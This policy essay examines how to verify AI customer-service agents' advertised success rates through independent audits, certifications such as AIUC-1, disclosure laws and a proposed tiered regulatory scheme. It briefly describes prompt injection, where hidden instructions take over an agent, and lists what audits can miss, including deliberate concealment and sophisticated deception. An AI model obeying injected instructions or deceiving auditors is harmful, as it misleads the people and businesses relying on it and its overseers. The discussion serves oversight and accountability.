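Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay an outside auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, less than the work should have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

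The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

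Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

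Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but they did not randomise the pay change separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's regulator had real power over the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Nobody has comparable power over the sellers of refund agents, although shops can refuse to buy.

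The finding about incentives probably applies here too, because a developer that chooses and pays its checker creates the same conflict of interest. An association of online shops could instead charge every developer the same fee, assign checkers at random and have a second checker repeat a fifth of the cases. Repeating the work would be easier than in Gujarat because the record of a refund stays the same, whereas emissions might have changed in the ten days that typically passed between an audit and the repeat visit.

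### What certificates for agents attest

Most of the assurance that sellers of agents can buy today concerns their controls. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares the main schemes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's general controls, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems, and accredited bodies certify that companies meet it.

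AIUC-1 is a certification scheme specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in areas such as security, safety and reliability. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. The scheme covers risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a message or web page take over an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced in June that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

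The scheme has some of the weaknesses of the old system in Gujarat. Zeltser points out that the seller chooses the auditor and decides which agent and tools the certificate covers. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to the way issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to catch dangerous agents, but an exaggerated success rate would cost the insurer nothing unless the policy covered it.

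None of these certificates is evidence that an agent resolves 45%, 60% or 90% of requests. A company can meet a management standard by testing its agent properly, recording a poor result and assigning someone to improve it, so two developers could hold the same certificate even though one sells a much better agent. AIUC-1 goes further than the other two by testing the agent, but an agent could resist every attack and still fail to settle most late returns. Fin's glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* describes the standard as a way to evaluate whether an agent has "appropriate controls". To support a success rate, a certificate would have to give the rate, the definition of success, the cases and the version tested.

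### Graded audits of frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its four assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
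| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

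Only the first level was achievable in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and two work for AIUC, so some could benefit if demand for audits grows.

At the first level, an auditor would largely take the refund agent's developer at its word and could easily miss the reviewers. At the second, the auditor would probably find them through interviews and logs, unless the company actively hid them. These audits cover a whole company's safety and security and would be far too expensive for a small developer, but any checker could adopt the practice of stating what a check could not have found.

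To protect auditors' independence, the proposal also calls for them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Such rules are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because Gujarat's formal safeguards achieved little while plants still chose and paid their auditors. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and the same rule is just as necessary for a cheap check of a success rate.

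### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. Logs can reveal how an agent works, and they contain customers' names, messages and purchases. Checking them also takes time that a small company may not have.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse a check of the success rate. The checker mainly needs to know how each case ended and who worked on it, and can learn this without seeing the agent's instructions or model. For anything more sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. But readers of a summary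 have to trust the auditor's judgement, so it matters more that the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the most revealing check uses real customers' cases. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley guide acknowledges that thorough logging can become continuous surveillance. It recommends recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and limiting how long a company keeps them. For the refund agent, the developer could replace names and addresses with codes before the checker sees a case. The developer would have to keep the logs until the 30-day window has closed and the checker has finished.

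Checking a sample takes less work and affects fewer customers. At ten minutes a case, 400 cases would take about 67 hours, and a second checker could repeat a fifth of them in another 13. This sample is enough to estimate how often people step in, but not to measure rare errors. At the true rate of about 5 wrong refunds per 10,000 attempts, it would most likely contain none. To measure these errors, the checker would have to plant errors and audit the developer's full search.

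Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The refund agent's checker should therefore withdraw a finding after any change that invalidates the developer's own figures. Between full checks, the checker could make a few anonymous purchases each month to see whether refunds have begun to take longer. If they have, that would be a good reason to sample the logs again.

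## Deciding what the law should require

No developer of a refund agent has to show a checker its logs, and few laws require it to publish a success rate. Lawmakers could leave disclosure to buyers and sellers, or make developers test their agents, publish the results or ask permission. Rules for other products offer four designs.

| Design | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Main weakness |
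|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence held privately | Any objective claim | The advertiser | Buyers never see the evidence |
| A prescribed test | A particular kind of claim, such as an amplifier's power | Whoever makes the claim | Sellers can drop the figure or tune the product to the test |
| Disclosure without a claim | Selling a product in a listed category | The product's developer | Buyers may not read it, and most products may fall outside the list |
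| Approval before sale | Wanting to sell the product | The developer, before it has earned anything | Delay, and approval of a version that is soon out of date |

US advertising law already follows the first design, so two developers can both lawfully advertise 90% and mean different things by it. Each of the other three designs would add to current law.

### Prescribing the test

When energy prices rose in the 1970s, sellers of home insulation advertised figures that buyers could not compare. The FTC's 1979 insulation rule adopted a single measure, the R-value, which measures how well a material resists heat flow. Manufacturers must test their insulation by specified laboratory methods at an average temperature of 75°F, print the result on the package and supply a fact sheet. An advertisement that gives an R-value must also give the thickness needed to reach it, and one that promises lower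 fuel bills must warn that savings vary.

The rule requires a package label even from a manufacturer that never advertises, so it goes somewhat further than a duty on claims. Under a 2018 amendment, a company that sells some other building product to reduce heat loss has to use the FTC's test methods only if it advertises an R-value.

The FTC's amplifier rule is a closer match for the refund agent, because the agency took 50 years to make the figures comparable. The 1974 rule applies to anyone who advertises the power of a home amplifier. For decades it let sellers choose some of the test conditions as long as they disclosed them. An amplifier produces more watts if the tester accepts more distortion or connects a different load, so two honest sellers could publish figures that weren't comparable. In 2024 the FTC fixed the conditions at a load of 8 ohms, the full range of audible frequencies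 and less than 1% distortion.

Sellers of customer-service agents are in roughly the same position as amplifier sellers before 2024. At the invented shop, the agent's success rate on attempts ranged from 75% to 82.5%, depending on how long the seller waited for customers to return. Requiring each seller to state its waiting period would help, but a shop still could not compare products measured over different periods, so a rule would have to set one period for all sellers.

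If a duty applies only to sellers who make a certain claim, a seller can avoid it by not making the claim. If the developer replaced "resolves 90% of requests" with "transforms your returns desk", a prescribed test would not apply, and shops would know less than before. The scope of the rule also matters. The amplifier rule covers only home equipment, and sellers of car amplifiers have long advertised inflated peak figures.

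### Disclosure whether or not the seller makes a claim

The EU AI Act requires disclosure from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the system's intended purpose, known limits, foreseeable risks, maintenance and need for human oversight. Most providers must also enter the instructions in a public EU database, so a buyer could read them before paying. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

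None of this applies yet, because the EU delayed the high-risk duties, which were due on 2 August 2026. The delay took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and support measures to be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

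The Act requires providers to declare their accuracy but doesn't settle how to measure it. Until standards do, two providers of hiring software could declare figures that are as hard to compare as the old amplifier ratings. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so its developer would have no obligations to a shop under these articles.

The United States tried something similar for health software. From January 2025, federally certified electronic record systems had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, its training data, known risks and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses,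 which sellers rarely disclose voluntarily.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has now repealed these duties. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but the final rule removed only 14. The rule still repealed the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

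ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. It also thought that the burden on developers was too heavy and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of about $108 million a year for the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

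Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the repeal, and that some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. I find this persuasive. A purchasing committee has time to study training data, unlike a doctor on a night shift, and could later compare the tool's results with the developer's promises. ONC could have kept the document and dropped only the requirement to show the information on clinicians' screens. Hospitals must now write the 31 items into their contracts, which a large hospital group can insist on more easily than a rural clinic.

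### Approval before sale

The FDA must approve the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, before anyone may sell them. The manufacturer has to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and it generally needs further approval for any change that could affect either. For most other devices that the FDA reviews, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

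Approval is the only one of the four designs that can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but it suits refund agents badly. A developer that changes its agent every week could need 52 approvals a year, and a regulator with a backlog would be judging versions that no shop still used. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so the manufacturer can make them without applying again. A similar rule for agents would help where the developer can foresee the changes, but a new underlying model may alter the agent in ways nobody planned.

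### Whether good sellers will disclose anyway

Economists have a well-known argument, set out by Grossman and Milgrom separately in 1981, that the law need not compel any of this. Suppose five developers sell refund agents that resolve 75%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 15% of requests without a person, and shops know the range but not which agent is which. If every developer stays silent, a shop will assume the average, 45%. The developers at 75% and 60% therefore publish to show they are better than that. The remaining three average 30%, so the developer at 45% publishes too. The last two average 22.5%, so the developer at 30% also publishes, and shops then know that the silent one is at 15%.

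The argument works only if shops know that each developer has measured its rate, publishing the rate costs little, and lying about it is impossible or at least too risky. None of these conditions holds reliably for agents. A developer that publishes no rate may never have run a proper test, and few shops could tell.

Shops must also treat silence as bad news, and experiments suggest that many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave one player a whole number from 1 to 5. The player could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the actual number.

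Players with low numbers often stayed silent, although in theory everyone with a number above 1 should show it. Silence benefited them because the second players guessed too high when they saw nothing. The second players became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true numbers afterwards. A shop that buys a refund agent once every few years and seldom discovers wrongly paid refunds gets very little feedback of that kind.

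The laboratory game was small and differs from a software market, but supermarkets provide similar evidence. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examines sales of salad dressing. Before US law required nutrition labels, most low-fat dressings had them and most of the fattiest did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so at least some buyers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat content.

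Even when disclosure is compulsory, a seller can comply in a way that few people understand. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required players to report their number truthfully but let them present it as a long string of numbers to add up. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because the readers made mistakes. A law on agents would therefore have to prescribe how sellers present information as well as what they disclose.

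### What publication did to restaurants and heart surgery

The most famous success of mandatory disclosure is much less certain than it used to be. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

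Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed the hospital figures with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading, so the grades probably don't explain the drop. Kitchens may still have become somewhat cleaner, but higher inspection scores are weak evidence of that, since inspectors may be reluctant to put a restaurant just below an A.

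Heart surgery is the more worrying case. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with elderly heart patients elsewhere. After publication began, hospitals operated on healthier patients, spending rose, and outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The paper concluded that publishing the rates had done harm, at least in the short run.

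Surgeons can see risks that a statistical adjustment misses, so turning away a frail patient can improve a surgeon's published rate. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, and 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Peterson and colleagues (1998), however, found that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell faster in New York than nationally, with no sign that the state's hospitals were sending more patients elsewhere. But they measured deaths among people who had the operation, and that figure improves if surgeons avoid the sickest. Dranove and colleagues also followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, which is the better group for judging the policy.

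If the law made developers publish the share of attempted requests that their agents resolve, the same thing would probably happen. The refund agent's developer could raise that rate by sending more of the hard requests to staff. This would do less harm than a surgeon turning a patient away, because staff would still answer the request. The harm would be greater if the shop had cut its staff because of the published rate.

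Publishing the share of all requests that the agent resolves removes that trick, but the developer can still raise the figure by choosing its customers. Suppose it serves two shops of equal size. The agent resolves 45% of requests without a person at one shop and 33% at the other, which has many late returns, so the average is 39%. If the developer drops the second shop, or quotes it a price it will refuse, it can publish 45% without improving the agent. The law should therefore require rates by type of request, which change much less when the developer picks easier customers.

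### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosure is one of the most common and least successful forms of regulation. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. Most people don't want to study every decision they face, and disclosures are too long and far too numerous. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. These requirements can protect companies from complaints or take the place of a rule that would work.

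The evidence mostly supports those who doubt that buyers read disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. That is probably too few to support the old reply that a few careful readers can push sellers to offer better terms to everyone.

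Craswell (2013) makes a better reply in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* by separating disclosures according to their purpose. Those meant to help a person understand a purchase do fail if nobody reads them, but others are meant to change what companies sell. A developer that has to publish how often its agent issues wrong refunds may reduce that rate because a rival, a journalist or a large customer might notice it, even if most shops never look.

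The readers differ too. A shop choosing a refund agent makes one large decision every few years and can hand the page to an accountant, while someone downloading a game wants to start playing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism still seems right about length. Lawmakers would be tempted to add training data, energy use and other worthy subjects, and the disclosure would soon be too long to be useful, like a licence agreement. The law should cap it at one page, so that anyone adding a line has to remove another.

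### Small firms and tests that age

A check costs about the same whether the developer has five customers or 500. Sampling 400 cases and repeating a fifth of them takes about 80 hours. At an assumed £40 an hour, that costs £3,200, which is £640 per customer for a developer with five customers and £6.40 for one with 500. Small developers should not be exempted altogether, because they have the shortest records and buyers know least about them. A simpler duty and a free tool that calculates the figures from their logs would be better.

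Tests for agents also go out of date. The FTC could prescribe a laboratory method for insulation because glass wool behaves today as it did in 1979. Public test sets for agents last a few years at best before the tasks become too easy or the answers leak, and one well-known set had errors in nearly half of its airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues want test sets that generate fresh variations, and repeated testing as the agent's environment changes. The FTC took more than three years to revise its amplifier rule, so it could hardly keep a prescribed test for agents up to date.

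For this reason, the law should prescribe how to measure an agent's performance, but not which tasks to test it on. It can define a request, a resolution, the waiting period, human involvement and the sampling method, then apply these rules to requests from real customers. The rules would go out of date far more slowly than any set of test questions.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies disclose information. Under the Supreme Court's leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, provided the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Court read that permission narrowly in *NIFLA* (2018), and lower courts disagree about how far it extends.

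Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation applied these cases to AI in their comments on the FTC's accuracy proposal. They think a well-drafted duty to publish a model card could survive. A duty to publish a system's standing instructions might too, because the text already exists and publishing it would not require the company to express a new opinion. They consider benchmarks too flawed to make compulsory today, but see a use for them as evidence for claims that developers choose to make, since that compels no new speech.

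Most of the refund agent's page would be fairly safe under this reasoning, because the number of requests, the share that staff handled and the number of wrong refunds found are facts. Requiring an autonomy level would be riskier, because researchers disagree about the scales, and requiring a seller to call its agent "unreliable" would be riskier still. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free", partly because it made a company condemn itself. A duty that applies only when the seller makes a claim is the safest, since it corrects something the seller chose to say.

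### Tying duties to autonomy and possible harm

Uniform requirements would be too strict for a tool that drafts emails and too lenient for one that moves money. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements scale with autonomy. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code before using it catches many of the errors, but nothing catches the errors of a customer-service agent that acts alone. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone.

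Companies have asked UK regulators for much the same thing. DRCF (2026), a summary of workshops about agents, reports that firms opposed a simple division between agents and other software. They wanted regulators to base duties on what a system does, how autonomous it is, and the risk in that setting, with finance treated differently from general office work. Companies that sell agents have an interest in flexible duties, and the summary does not say how many firms held this view. But their position matches the academic recommendation, and a single rulebook for everything would be hard to defend.

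Using autonomy as the trigger creates a loophole, though. If duties fall away when a person approves each action, a developer can hire someone to approve everything without checking it. Genuine human review can be very valuable. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to authorise treatments. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so the reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved. A developer that wants lighter duties on the grounds of human review should have to publish how often its reviewers reverse the agent's decisions and what share of planted errors they catch.

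Many products also let customers turn off approvals. The law should classify such a product by the most autonomous setting it offers. Otherwise, developers will ship it with approvals on and let every customer turn them off.

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organisations could require minimum scores before they move an agent from a trial to real work. That is sensible as a company's own policy, but it would be a mistake as a general legal minimum, because an agent that resolves 45% of refund requests can be well worth buying at the right price. They also warn that developers can game reliability scores and that a good score might be used to justify releasing an agent too early. A legal pass mark would make both more tempting.

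### A tiered scheme

The duty to hold evidence for a claim would continue to apply to everyone. Three tiers would sit on top of it.

| Tier | Which agents | What the developer must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any agent advertised with a success rate or as working without people | Measure the claim by the prescribed method and publish a one-page result | The FTC in the United States; advertising and consumer authorities elsewhere |
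| 2 | Agents that could cause more than a set loss before a person could stop them, whatever the advertising | Publish the same page with the rate of wrong actions, and accept a checker whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly | The same authorities, with access to logs |
| 3 | Agents that could kill or seriously injure someone through a single error | Obtain approval for the product and for a plan of future changes | The regulator for that field, such as the FDA for medical devices |

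The threshold for tier 2 should count every customer on the same version, because one fault can affect them all on the same day. At the hypothetical shop, the agent attempts about 267 requests a day and can pay up to £200 on each, so it could lose about £53,000 in a day. The possible daily loss is about £2.7 million across 50 such shops and about £270,000 across five. With a £1 million threshold, the developer with five shops would stay in tier 1 without an exemption for small firms.

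The larger developer could get below the threshold by making its agent safer. Limiting refunds to £15,000 a day at each shop would still cover a normal day's refunds of about £10,000, and would cut the possible loss across 50 shops to £750,000. The law would need separate thresholds for harms that are hard to measure in money, such as data exposure, which could be measured by the number of people whose data one fault could expose.

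In the United States, tier 1 would need a formal FTC rule. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of a rule. The insulation rule relies on test methods written by a private standards body, and NIST could write them for agents. Tier 2 would almost certainly need a new law from Congress, which seems unlikely soon because the federal government has just repealed the closest federal equivalent. European countries and the United Kingdom would also have to legislate, because their strongest powers protect consumers rather than businesses such as shops.

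The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown such a scheme would work, but its costs are certain. The best-known evidence from restaurants has not held up, publication may have harmed heart patients, and the hospital software rules ended before anyone measured what they achieved. This is a serious argument against tier 2. It is weaker against tier 1, which mainly makes sellers who already advertise a number calculate it the same way, and against tier 3, which largely follows existing practice.

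Lawmakers could test whether publication helps by introducing tier 2 in stages. For the first two years, they could choose by lot which kinds of agent have to publish their rates of wrong actions, and have the same checkers measure the rates for the rest confidentially. If the agents with published rates did no better than the others by the end of that period, or had started to decline more of the hard cases, lawmakers should drop the tier.
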